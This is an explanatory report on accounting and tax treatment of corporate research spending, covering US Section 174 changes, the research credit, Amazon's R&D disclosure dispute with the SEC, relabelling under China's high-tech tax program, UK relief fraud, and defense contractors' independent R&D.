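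The IASB has a broader project to review IAS 38 comprehensively. According to an IASB staff paper, one of the project's goals, set in May 2025, is to make the standard suit newer types of intangibles better. According to the IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026), the board decided on 19 November 2026, with 12 of its 13 members in favor, to start work on better disclosure and on a targeted review of when companies should recognize an intangible asset. The board will begin the review by assessing whether the problems people have raised show that parts of the recognition rules aren't working as intended.

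The board has not decided to change the six conditions. It still has to decide whether it can make separate, limited improvements or needs to do more work first. According to slides from the IFRS Foundation (2026), the IASB's parent body, a consultative document on intangible assets is expected in 2028, so a substantial rewrite of IAS 38 is unlikely to take effect before the end of the decade.

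## Why does the tax return show a different research figure?

A US company reports one research figure to investors and calculates others for its tax return. Statement No. 2 governs the figure for investors, and Congress writes the tax rules. Congress has used those rules both to encourage research and to raise revenue, and has changed them twice since 2017.

### The deduction since 1954

From 1954 until 2022, Section 174 of the tax code let companies choose how to treat research costs. Under the old wording, reprinted in Justia's *Research and experimental expenditures* (2020), a taxpayer "may treat" these costs as expenses and deduct them from that year's taxable income. A company could instead capitalize and amortize them, but few seem to have done so, according to *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025). For most companies, then, research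 reduced taxable income and reported profit at about the same time.

For tax years beginning after 2021, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 required companies to amortize domestic research costs over five years and foreign research costs over fifteen, instead of letting them deduct the costs immediately. The law classed software development as research, so companies had to amortize those costs too.

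Rebecca Lester, one of the three researchers, told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that Congress included the rule "simply to make the math work". On paper, it offset part of the cost of the 2017 tax cuts. Legislators expected to repeal it before it took effect but failed to.

Public Law 119-21, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA), became law on 4 July 2025 and added Section 174A to the tax code. For tax years beginning after 2024, a company can again deduct all its domestic research costs immediately, or elect to spread them over at least 60 months. Software development still counts as research.

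Companies must still deduct foreign research costs over fifteen years. If a company abandons a foreign project, it must keep amortizing the remaining cost rather than deduct it all at once, according to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025). The Tax Foundation, a research group, suggests that Congress may have left foreign research out to limit the law's budgetary cost and to bring research back to the United States. It warns that less research abroad could instead reduce US production, for example if US factories depend on discoveries made in foreign laboratories.

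### A tax bill without a profit

Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 million dollars, spends all of it on domestic research and has no other costs. If it can deduct the research immediately, it has no taxable income and owes nothing. Under five-year amortization, the law treats the spending as if it occurred at the midpoint of the year, so the firm deducts only half of one fifth that year, or 10 million. It has taxable income of 90 million and, at the federal rate of 21 percent, owes 18.9 million. Because it has already spent all its revenue, it has to borrow or use savings to pay the tax.

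The next table shows what happens if the firm repeats this every year. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Research spending | Deduction | Taxable income | Tax due | Pre-tax profit under GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 18.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 14.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

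By year 6 the firm has paid $52.5 million in tax without making a profit. It gets that money back only if it later cuts its research and has enough income to use the remaining deductions. The chief executive of Raytheon, the defense company, called the arrangement "our little loan to the government" and told analysts in January 2023 that amortization had cost the company $1.6 billion the previous year.

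If the firm had spent the money on research abroad, it could have deducted only 3.3 million dollars in the first year, and its tax would have been 20.3 million dollars. This rule still applies to foreign research.

The financial statements show 100 million dollars of research expense every year because Topic 730 doesn't depend on tax law. In year 1 the firm owes 18.9 million in tax but also holds 90 million of unused deductions, which could save it 18.9 million in later years. Under GAAP, it can record that future saving as a deferred tax asset, which offsets the tax it owes and brings its reported tax expense to zero. If the firm probably won't earn enough to use the deductions, it has to write the asset down and report a loss.

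Outsiders can use the deferred tax asset to estimate how much research spending a company has yet to deduct. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb disclosed an asset of about $1.6 billion for capitalized research at the end of 2022. Dividing that by the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate implies roughly $7.5 billion of research costs not yet deducted. Cowx and colleagues found such disclosures at 570 companies, totaling $59 billion in postponed tax savings.

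### Clearing the backlog

The 2025 law also covers domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024 that companies had not finished deducting. A company can keep to the old schedule, deduct the whole remainder in its 2025 tax year, or split it equally between 2025 and 2026. EY's *IRS issues guidance on OBBBA elections and method changes* (2025) advises companies to model the options before choosing.

The choice can make the tax figure very different from actual spending. If years 1 to 3 in the table are 2022 to 2024, the firm has deducted 90 million of the 300 million dollars it spent and has 210 million left. If it deducts the whole remainder in 2025, its research deduction that year is 310 million dollars, though it spent 100 million. Its revenue is 100 million, so most of the deduction becomes a loss that it carries forward. If it keeps the remainder on the old schedule, its 2025 deduction is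 160 million.

Small businesses with average annual receipts under $31 million could also apply the new rule retroactively to 2022, according to SBTC, a group for small technology companies. They had to make the election by 6 July 2026 or by their deadline for claiming a refund, whichever came first, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

The largest companies are also subject to the corporate alternative minimum tax, which starts from the profit in their financial statements. They had already subtracted their 2022 to 2024 research costs in calculating that profit, so the catch-up deductions in 2025 lowered their ordinary taxable income but not their income for the minimum tax. Bloomberg Law's *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy* reports that the Treasury and the IRS responded with Notice 2026-7, which adjusts the minimum tax calculation to bring the two measures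 of income closer together.

### The research credit

Section 41 of the tax code gives companies a separate benefit, the research credit, which Congress created in 1981 and made permanent in 2015. A dollar of credit reduces a company's tax by a dollar, while a dollar of deduction saves only 21 cents because it reduces the income taxed at 21 percent. In 2021, research deductions of $327 billion saved corporations about $69 billion, according to SIEPR, while Cowx and colleagues put the credits claimed that year at $22.4 billion.

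The credit has a narrower definition of research than the deduction. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) set out a four-part test:

1. The costs count as domestic research under Section 174A.
2. The aim is to discover information that is technological in nature.
3. The company intends to use the information in a new or improved "business component", which can be a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention.
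4. Substantially all of the work is a process of experimentation that relates to function, performance, reliability or quality.

A company applies the test to each business component separately. Snapping three candidate hinges to find the strongest would probably pass. The credit excludes research after commercial production begins, adapting a product to one customer's needs, and copying an existing product. It also excludes research in the social sciences, arts or humanities and research that someone else funds.

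Even when a project passes, only some of its costs count. The company can include wages, supplies, some computer rentals and usually 65 percent of what it pays contractors. Wages count for the scientist, the scientist's immediate supervisor and the worker who cleans the equipment, but not for the payroll clerk or the supervisor's own manager. Computer rentals count only if the computers are off the company's premises and the company is neither their operator nor their primary user. Depreciation on computers the company owns doesn't count.

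The credit is meant to reward increases in research, so a company earns it only on spending above a base amount. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes two methods, with rates of 20 and 14 percent. Under the 14 percent method, the base is half the average of the previous three years' qualified spending. A company whose qualified spending never changes therefore earns 14 percent on half of it, or 7 cents per qualified dollar. The company must also either reduce its research deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a credit that is 21 percent smaller.

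### Project-level reporting to the IRS

Companies claim the credit on Form 6765, and the form's new Section G requires much more detail than GAAP does. A company lists its business components in order of cost until it has covered 80 percent of its qualified spending or listed 50 components. For each one, it gives a name or code and the amounts spent on wages, supplies, computer rental and contractors. It also breaks down the wages by whether they were for doing, supervising or supporting the research.

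The IRS first planned to require Section G for 2025, according to the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, but made it optional for that year. It is required for tax years beginning after 2025, so most companies will first complete it in 2027. A company is exempt if its qualified spending is no more than $1.5 million and its average receipts are no more than $50 million. The final instructions clarified that receipts are averaged over the previous three tax years (KPMG, 2026). Some start-ups that use the credit against payroll taxes are also exempt.

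Large companies can report an audited total, adjusted for the credit, in place of much of the project detail. If a company has at least $10 million in assets and its audited GAAP statements disclose research expense, it can use an IRS procedure called the ASC 730 Directive to make the adjustment. The company then reports the adjusted amount as a single entry in Section G. If that entry covers at least 80 percent of its qualified spending, the company doesn't have to list any individual projects.

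Investors don't see any of this, because tax returns are confidential.

### One company, three totals

The hypothetical company below reports three different research totals for 2026, all correct. It has just opened its laboratory abroad, and for simplicity its depreciation is the same for tax and GAAP. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Cost | GAAP research expense | Research deduction | Qualified spending for the credit |
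|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of researchers in the US | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Supplies for US experiments | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trials by a US contractor | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Depreciation and power at the US laboratory | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Laboratory abroad | 15 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Software for the company's own payroll | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **91.5** | **68** |

The payroll software counts for the deduction because tax law treats all software development as research. Topic 730 excludes it because it is an administrative tool. The credit also excludes such software unless it is innovative, financially risky to develop and not available to buy.

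Under the rules for 2022 to 2024, the company could have deducted only 9.6 million dollars in the first year, although its GAAP expense would still have been 100 million. A change in the deduction from one year to the next may therefore reflect a new law rather than a change in research.

### Did companies cut research when the deduction shrank?

Amortization delays a company's deductions, which makes them worth less even though the total is the same. Cowx and colleagues calculated that, at an 8 percent discount rate, amortization raised the after-tax cost of research by about 4.5 percent for the average company in their sample.

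One study measured the response to the rule by comparing companies whose financial years end at different times. The rule applied to tax years that began in 2022, so it affected companies with December year ends first. Companies whose years ended in September, October or November had several more months under the old rule. The sample had 1,011 listed US companies, 918 of them with December year ends.

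At the December companies, cash taxes as a share of pre-tax profit rose about ten percentage points more than at the others. Research spending fell by an average of 4.5 percent, with falls of close to 12 percent at the most research-intensive companies and about 11 percent at those that operated only in the United States. Companies short of money cut research by 14 percent on one measure of financial weakness and 26 percent on another. Stronger companies largely maintained their research but bought back fewer shares and, by some measures, invested less in equipment.

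A 4.5 percent rise in cost could plausibly cause an average cut of 4.5 percent. The larger cuts at weaker companies are harder to explain by cost alone, which suggests these companies lacked the cash to pay the tax.

The dollar estimates are less reliable. The paper estimates that the most research-intensive companies cut $18.0 billion in the first year, but the draft by Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2024) put the figure at $12.2 billion. The researchers multiplied an average percentage response by the companies' average assets. A few very large companies raise average assets a great deal, so if they cut proportionally less than small ones, the total is too high.

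The timing is also a little odd, because quarterly data show the decline starting in the first three months of 2022, when many executives still expected Congress to repeal the rule and so had little reason to cut research over it. Leidos, a defense contractor, made no payments related to the rule in 2022 because it expected a repeal. Rising interest rates may explain part of the decline, since they made it harder for research-heavy companies to raise money that year. The researchers weighted the two groups to make them similar, and the groups' research spending had followed similar trends before 2022. But the comparison group had only 93 companies, so the results could be distorted if rising rates affected the two groups differently.

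Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, found that in 2012 to 2016 the average company's tax benefits from research were worth 36 cents per dollar spent, but those of young, small companies with losses were worth only 23 cents. Companies that get less from the deduction should lose less when it shrinks, but amortization can turn a loss into taxable income, as it did for the firm with 100 million dollars of revenue. When Cowx and colleagues repeated their tests on companies that probably had taxable income, they still found cuts among the financially weak ones.

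Some of the measured decline may be relabelling, since amortization gave companies a reason to classify fewer costs as research. But the pattern resembles the one after 1974, when small, indebted companies seem to have cut research and large ones mostly didn't. The 1974 rule changed reported profit without changing cash flow, while the 2022 rule changed cash flow but had little effect on reported profit.

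The 2025 law provides another way to test whether the tax caused the cuts in research. It also applied first to companies with December year ends, so if the tax was the cause, research at those companies should have recovered earlier than at the others.

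## How far can managers shape the research figure they report?

Part of the fall in reported US research spending after the 2022 tax change may have come from companies classifying the same work as something other than research. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a real cut in research.

Managers can shape the reported figure in three ways. They can leave it out or include it in a broader total. They can relabel costs as research, or as something else, without changing what the company spends. Or they can change the spending itself, which accountants call real earnings management when the purpose is to reach a profit target.

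Suppose a hypothetical company has revenue of $600 million and spends $400 million to make its products. The table shows how each choice affects the rest of its income statement, in millions of dollars.

| What the company does | Research | Administration | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports both lines as they are | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Combines the two lines | not shown | 160 for both | 40 |
| Relabels 10 of administration as research | 70 | 90 | 40 |
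| Cuts research by 10 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Unlike cutting research spending, relabelling research as administration, or the reverse, doesn't change a US company's net profit, because both are expenses under GAAP. A company does benefit from relabelling when someone rewards or penalizes spending classified as research, as tax authorities do. Relabelling can also improve a subtotal. If this company moved $10 million of production costs into research, its gross profit would rise from $200 million to $210 million, while its net profit stayed at $40 million.

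### Blanks that aren't zeros

Many companies report no research figure. Topic 730 requires a total, but like other GAAP requirements it doesn't apply to amounts too small to matter to investors. A missing figure could therefore mean no research, a little research, or a good deal of research reported under another heading. Many companies that report under IFRS also omit the figure.

Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, checked patent records for companies that left research spending blank in their accounts. Of these companies, 10.5 percent filed for and received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported research spending of zero. This implies that fewer than 1 percent of the zero reporters obtained patents. A reported zero is therefore fairly good evidence that a company does little or no research, and much stronger evidence than a blank.

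The companies that had patents but reported no research spending were mostly ordinary innovators. Their patent filings resembled those of the bottom 90 to 95 percent of companies that did report research, rather than those of the few that patent most heavily.

The 10.5 percent probably understates how many of the companies that report no research figure do research, since many firms keep their discoveries secret instead of patenting them. But a patent doesn't prove that a company left out a large sum, because the work behind it may have cost little or been paid for years earlier.

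Koh and Reeb offer better evidence that companies leave research spending unreported partly by choice. They looked at companies whose auditor changed for reasons outside the companies' control. After the change, companies that had patents but had reported no research spending became more likely to report some. A new auditor is unlikely to make a company start doing research, so the change was probably in the reporting.

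Economists who study many companies at once often drop those that report no research figure, or count their research as zero. If small companies leave the figure blank more often than large ones do, entering zeros will exaggerate how much less research small companies do.

In *Deleting Unreported Innovation*, Koh, Reeb and colleagues (2022) tested six ways of handling missing R&D figures. They found that dropping companies that don't report R&D can bias the results, as can the common practice of entering zero and adding a marker for the missing figure. Dropping companies without patents was especially bad because it produced apparent effects where there were none. They recommend multiple imputation, in which the researcher fills each gap several times with plausible values estimated from other companies, then combines the results. This is better than entering zero, but the values are still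 guesses about figures the companies could have reported.

### Amazon's combined line

A company can also include its research in a very large expense line without showing how much of the line is research. Amazon has done this since its 1999 annual report, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon Doesn't Believe in Research and Development Spending*. For many years Amazon called the line "technology and content". It included engineers' pay and the cost of computing equipment, but also the pay of staff who selected merchandise and wrote editorial content for the website.

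In September 2017 the SEC asked Amazon to disclose its total research and development expense for each year, as Topic 730 requires. SEC staff also asked why Amazon combined content costs with technology costs, which the staff understood to be mostly research. The SEC repeated its request for a total in November.

Amazon replied in December that it didn't manage its business that way. Its employees worked on several projects at once, some new and some routine improvements, and it budgeted for all of them together. It argued that the 1974 rule was intended for planned projects with specific objectives, which was not how Amazon worked. It said a figure limited to the standard's definition would understate how much it was investing in innovation.

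The SEC wrote to Amazon again in January 2018 to ask whether the amount was large, whether Amazon could estimate it, and if not, why not. The staff thought that if Amazon couldn't identify its research costs, it should say so in its accounts.

Amazon's answer used the example of its voice assistant, Alexa. It said it had spent less on designing and testing the original Alexa than on refining it afterwards, yet the refined version was clearly a different product from the one it launched. The work fell on a continuum between the standard's two lists, so any dividing line would be subjective. Amazon also said the figure was not material, meaning that investors wouldn't consider it important. It had checked three years of calls with analysts and found one question about research costs, which in its view rested on a mistaken assumption that those costs would eventually trail off.

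The Alexa example describes a real difficulty, since a team that changes a product every week may do both significant and routine work on the same day. The rest of the argument is weaker. Amazon could have published the narrow figure alongside its own broader one and explained the difference. The shortage of questions from analysts is also weak evidence, since they have limited time on a call and may not use it to ask for a number they know the company doesn't publish.

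Amazon claims the US research credit, which requires it to identify qualifying research. The credit covers too little for the tax figure to replace the research figure Amazon doesn't report to investors. Still, it is hard to believe that a company able to identify research for the IRS can't estimate its research spending for investors.

In March 2018 William Thompson, the SEC branch chief who had signed the first letter, told Amazon that the staff had completed their review. He didn't demand a figure or endorse Amazon's reasoning, and he reminded the company that it remained responsible for its disclosures whether or not the staff acted.

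Seven years later, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon about tax deductions for research. The company told her that it was one of the largest spenders on research and development, at "tens of billions of dollars each year", which is the most precise figure it has given publicly.

Amazon's line, now called "technology and infrastructure", rose from $88.5 billion in 2024 to $108.5 billion in 2025. It includes depreciation, rent and power for the data centers behind Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon attributed the increase mainly to infrastructure. A reader who treated the whole line as research would overstate Amazon's research spending in both years and might mistake data center expansion for growth in research.

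### Relabelling to reach a tax threshold

Relabelling other costs as research is harder to detect than not reporting a research figure, because outsiders can't see which costs went into the reported total. The best evidence comes from China, where a program gave companies a very large tax cut for reaching an exact R&D threshold. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the program in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, using confidential tax returns from about 300,000 manufacturers a year.

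From 2008, China's ordinary corporate tax rate was 25 percent, but a company that qualified as a high-tech enterprise could pay 15 percent. One condition was a minimum ratio of research spending to sales: 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. A large company with sales of 1 billion yuan therefore had to report at least 30 million yuan of research spending to qualify. If it reported 29 million and had taxable profit of 80 million, it would owe 20 million yuan in tax. Reporting another million of research spending could reduce that to about 12 million.

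An unusual number of companies reported just enough research to qualify for the tax cut. Without it, large companies would have had no reason to cluster just above 3 percent of sales. In the tax data, large companies clustered at 3 percent, medium ones at 4 percent and small ones at 6 percent, and no group clustered at another group's threshold. Before 2008, when the only threshold was 5 percent, companies clustered there. Large foreign-owned companies already had low tax rates before 2008 and showed no clustering then, but they clustered at 3 percent after the reform ended those rates.

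To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of companies at each level of research, leaving out the region around the threshold. They used the curve to estimate how many companies would have been in that region without the program. They estimated that in 2011 the program raised average reported research in the affected region by about 25 percent for large companies, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones.

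The next step was to find out how much of this increase in reported research was real. Chinese accounts classify research as an administrative expense, along with costs such as office salaries and business travel. A company that relabels a manager's travel as research should therefore report higher research expenses and lower administrative expenses of other kinds.

The tax returns showed that large companies' other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the 3 percent threshold, by 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. The drops were 1.4 percent of sales for small companies and 1.3 percent for medium ones, and each group's drop appeared only at its own threshold. Chen and colleagues found no similar pattern in other types of expense, and no sign that companies understated their sales to make research look like a larger share of them.

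The tax system may explain why companies chose this method. China's value-added tax gives the authorities a record of invoices between companies, so inventing a purchase is difficult. Relabelling a real expense is easier, and an auditor may not notice.

Companies just above the threshold chose to be there and may differ from those just below, so the drop at the threshold isn't a reliable measure of relabelling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the tax saving against the cost of doing more research, the risk of relabelling and the trouble of getting certified. They adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated companies reproduced the patterns in the tax data.

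According to the model, companies relabelled 24.2 percent of their reported research on average. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. The companies with the poorest opportunities for useful research relabelled the most.

The 24.2 percent is a share of all reported research, so relabelling could account for a much larger share of the increase. Suppose the company with sales of 1 billion yuan reports exactly 30 million of research, of which 7.3 million (24.2 percent) is relabelled and 22.7 million is real. If its real research rose by 16.4 percent, as the median company's did in the model, it would have spent about 19.5 million without the program. Its reported research therefore rose by 10.5 million, and relabelling accounts for about 70 percent of that rise. This example combines an average with a median, so it only illustrates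 the effect and shouldn't be taken as an estimate for China as a whole.

Relabelling may not explain the whole drop in administrative expenses, because some companies may have moved real resources from administration to research or started to record research they had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimation assuming that a quarter of the drop had these causes. The implied cost of relabelling rose slightly and their other estimates hardly changed. But they fitted the model only to large companies, which do more than 80 percent of the research, so the 24.2 percent figure may not apply to small ones.

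In the model, a larger tax cut also leads to more relabelling. With the threshold at 6 percent of sales, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent would raise the relabelled share of research by almost ten percentage points. The larger cut brings in companies with less useful research to do, which can qualify more cheaply by relabelling.

Chen and colleagues found that when companies can easily relabel other spending as research, a threshold like this can encourage real research more cheaply than an ordinary tax credit. Fewer companies apply, so the authorities can check each one more carefully. Economists usually dislike such thresholds, however, because a tiny change can bring a large reward.

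China has since required listed companies to show research spending on its own line of the income statement. Previously, they included it in administrative expenses and gave details in a note. After the change, companies reported more research spending but produced less innovation per unit of reported spending. Relabelling other expenses as research would explain both results, but so would rushing into worse projects.

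### Research credits in the United States and Britain

The rules for the US research credit are ambiguous about some costs, such as how much of a supervisor's time qualifies. Laplante and colleagues (2019), in *Limits of tax regulation*, examined whether companies use this ambiguity to classify indirect costs as research. They estimated how much each company did this and compared the estimate with its effective tax rate, the share of its profit that goes to tax. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a typical company and a fairly aggressive one, was associated with a tax rate about 1.7 percent lower in the financial statements and 1.5 percent lower when based on cash taxes paid.

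These savings are small compared with the Chinese ones, and some of them may not last. Companies that did more of this also recorded larger liabilities for uncertain tax benefits, the amounts they set aside in case the IRS rejects a claim. They seem to have known that some of their claims were open to challenge. But a company with a reasonable claim under a vague rule should also set something aside, so the liabilities don't prove abuse.

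Britain is unusual in publishing an official estimate of how much of its research tax relief goes to invalid claims. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, first put error and fraud for 2020-21 at £336 million, then raised the estimate to £1.1 billion, according to MoneyAge's *HMRC reports £1.1bn in tax relief error and fraud estimates*. The estimate for 2021-22 was £1.34 billion, or 17.6 percent of the relief. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) reported that it fell to £759 million, or 9.9 percent, in 2022-23, after HMRC tightened the rules and checked more claims.

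HMRC estimated that fraud and error made up 5.9 percent of the cost of R&D tax relief in 2024-25, or £481 million. The relief cost £8.2 billion in total that year, according to *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*, an analysis by the accounting firm BDO.

The decline is large enough that enforcement probably reduced bad claims. But the latest estimate is less certain because HMRC has had less time to examine claims for recent years, and its first estimate for 2020-21 was less than a third of the later one. The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government's accounts, still found material levels of fraud and error in the relief in 2025-26, and its head qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts partly for that reason. He has expressed concern every year since HMRC began estimating the problem in 2019-20, according to the tax information service Ross Martin.

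The British figures include honest mistakes as well as relabelling, and critics told the BBC that some claimants did no research at all. The underlying problem is still similar, because HMRC pays more when a cost counts as research and can't examine every claim closely.

### Cutting research to reach a profit target

Tax relief gives companies a reason to report more research, while profit targets give them a reason to report less. Renaming an expense doesn't raise net profit under GAAP, so a manager who needs a higher profit has to spend less.

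Immediate expensing makes research a convenient place to cut. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $200 million, but it is on course to earn $196 million. Ignoring tax, it can close the gap by postponing $4 million of research. If it had to capitalize research and amortize it in five equal parts, starting in the year of the spending, the same cut would raise this year's profit by only $0.8 million, so it would have to cut $20 million to reach the target.

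Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, found that research spending tended to fall in chief executives' last years in office, but less so when the executive owned more of the company's shares. Departing executives have an unusually clear conflict of interest, because research lowers the profit on which this year's bonus may depend, while a successor will get credit for the results. Capitalized investment showed no matching fall. If the executives had simply lost interest in the long term, one would expect them to cut spending on factories as well.

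Pressure can also come from shareholders. Brian Bushee (1998), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, studied companies that could reverse a small fall in profit by cutting research. Companies were less likely to make the cut when institutions, such as pension funds, held a large share of their stock. But the likelihood rose significantly when much of the stock belonged to institutions that traded often and followed recent price movements. Those owners may sell after one bad quarter, so managers who want to keep them have more reason to avoid reporting one.

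For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 finance executives on what they would do if their company was about to miss a profit target. Around 80 percent said they would reduce discretionary spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Far fewer admitted they would change an accounting assumption.

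The survey asked whether executives would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target, so the 80 percent doesn't show how many companies have actually cut research. Advertising and maintenance may be easier to postpone. The survey also came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, when few executives would have wanted to admit to manipulating the books, while cutting a budget is legal and much easier to admit to.

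Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) compares actual research spending at US companies whose profit just met analysts' forecasts with spending at companies that just missed. The difference can be a cent per share, so without manipulation the two groups should be almost identical. But research spending grew more slowly at the companies that just met the forecast, and they produced less innovation afterwards. Managers who just missed were paid less, which would give managers a motive to hold back research spending.

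Terry's comparison follows the same logic as the Chinese study, but the Chinese companies gathered just above a threshold by reporting more research, while some US companies seem to reach the forecast by doing less. The comparison can't identify which companies cut research on purpose, since many of those just above the forecast got there by luck or by selling more.

Companies that can't adjust their profit by other means may be more tempted to cut research spending. *Does Accounting Conservatism Impede Corporate Innovation?* links weaker innovation to accounting that records losses more promptly than gains, particularly where a company finds it hard to shift profit between periods by adjusting its accounting estimates. A regulator who makes those adjustments harder may therefore make reported profits more reliable but also prompt more cuts in research.

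### Were the projects worth keeping?

Cutting research to meet a profit target may benefit shareholders. Managers have pet projects, and a research project is easy to defend because nobody can prove that it won't work. After a bad quarter, a company has a good reason to review its projects and drop the ones that should have ended years earlier.

Dechow and Sloan found no evidence that departing executives' research cuts were associated with poor company performance. In Terry's model of the whole economy, profit targets are useful because they discipline managers whose interests differ from those of shareholders, but he estimates that the lost innovation still leaves society slightly worse off. A target can benefit a company's owners even if it slows economic growth, because other companies would have learned from some of the canceled research.

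Bushee found that cuts were more likely at companies whose owners trade frequently than at those held by long-term institutions. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the cuts mostly remove waste, because long-term institutions have the most to gain from ending bad projects, so cuts should be common at the companies they own. However, long-term investors may pick companies with better research to begin with, which would leave less waste to remove.

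The timing of the cuts is also suspicious. They seem to cluster where a small saving is enough to meet the profit forecast, but a project's worth doesn't depend on how close profit is to the forecast. A defender of the cuts could reply that managers only confront waste under pressure, and the timing alone can't settle the matter.

Nobody knows what the canceled projects would have produced. A company's later patents are an imperfect substitute, because a wasteful project can also produce patents that nobody uses. How often subsequent patents cite them is a better sign of quality. *Does Accounting Conservatism Impede Corporate Innovation?* reports that the patents of companies with cautious accounts receive fewer citations, so their innovation is lower in quality as well as quantity. It also found that research is less productive when effort fluctuates from year to year. A research team disbanded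 in December to protect the annual profit may be expensive to rebuild in February.

Some cuts surely remove waste, but a profit target is a poor way to choose which projects to end, because the saving counts in full toward this quarter's profit whether the project was hopeless or nearly finished.

### What each incentive predicts

Managers tend to shift costs into categories that are rewarded and out of those that are penalized. Readers need to know what the company gains from a research figure to predict which way it is biased, and several incentives can apply at once.

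A tax credit or lower tax rate tied to research should increase reported research, partly because firms do more of it and partly because they relabel other costs as research. Relabelling should be most common for costs near the boundary, such as the pay of managers who spend part of their time on research. Because relabelling can move costs from administration to research, the total of the two should rise by less than research alone. Delaying the deduction for research costs, as the US did from 2022 to 2024, should have the opposite effect.

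Managers are likely to cut actual research and development spending to meet a profit target, especially in the last months of a financial year and when the company is just short of the target. Under IAS 38, a company could raise profit without cutting spending by capitalizing more of its development costs.

If investors watch gross profit closely, a company has a reason to classify production costs as research. A company worried about competitors is more likely to leave its research spending undisclosed or report it within a broader category, because a detailed figure might reveal where the company is heading.

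These incentives can also conflict within a company. Large US companies may start from their audited research expense when they calculate the research credit, so a manager who reports research to investors as administrative expense could make the tax claim harder to support. This discourages understating research expense to some extent, but not overstating it, since a higher figure would help the tax claim.

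The incentives predict the direction of the bias better than its size, which varied widely among Chinese companies under the same tax program. Readers who suspect relabelling can therefore check whether other expenses on the income statement fell in the same year. If research rises by $10 million while administration falls by $10 million and the number of researchers stays the same, the company has probably relabelled administrative costs as research.

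## How does the US government check research costs it helps to pay for?

Defense contractors have their own reason to classify costs as research, because the US government helps to pay for research it hasn't ordered. A contractor chooses and runs this independent research and development (IRAD), then recovers part of the cost through the prices of its government contracts. Investors see at most one total, but the government can ask which projects the money went to and inspect the records.

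The Defense Department reimburses contractors about $4 billion to $5 billion a year for IRAD, according to *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. From 2014 to 2018, these reimbursements grew by about 12 percent a year, more than twice as fast as the department's own science and technology budget.

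### Why the government pays

When the Defense Department orders research, it sets the objectives in a contract and pays for the work from its research budget. It does not specify independent research and development (IRAD) projects or fund them directly. Instead, the contractor adds their cost to its overhead, along with the cost of its lawyers and accountants, and charges a share of that overhead to each contract.

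A company that sells cars or medicines recovers its research costs through whatever price customers will pay. The Defense Department often bases what it pays on the contractor's costs, and it is the main or only customer for many contractors. If research weren't an allowable cost, these contractors would have to fund it from their profit and would presumably do less of it. Judge Bryson (2010) wrote in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* that spreading the cost over many contracts encourages general research, which ultimately improves the products a contractor offers the government.

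The government gets fewer rights to inventions from independent research and development (IRAD) than from research it orders. If a contractor conceives an invention, or first makes it work, while performing a government contract, the government receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it. The government gets no such licence for an invention that comes out of IRAD, even if it reimbursed part of the cost, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2006) explained.

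### What counts as IRAD

Two sets of rules define independent research and development (IRAD). The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, determines whether a contractor may recover a cost, and Cost Accounting Standard 420, issued in 1979, determines which contracts the cost is charged to. According to the standard's preamble, reprinted in GovCWiki's *Cost Accounting Standard 420*, the standard grew out of a GAO report that had identified problems in how contractors assigned costs to research projects, spread those costs over contracts and defined the work.

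The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* (2026) covers four kinds of work:

- basic research
- applied research, which tries to exploit discoveries and advance the state of the art
- development, meaning the design and testing of a potential new or improved product or service
- studies that look for desirable new systems or equipment

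The purchasing rule excludes work that a grant sponsors or that is "required in the performance of a contract". Topic 730 similarly excludes contract research. But the purchasing rule defines development more narrowly than GAAP does, leaving out production methods and tools that the contractor doesn't intend to sell.

Bid and proposal costs are a separate category under the same rules. They include what a contractor spends to prepare, submit and support offers for possible contracts, whether with the government or anyone else. An engineer who prepares technical data for an offer is doing bid work, even if the work resembles research.

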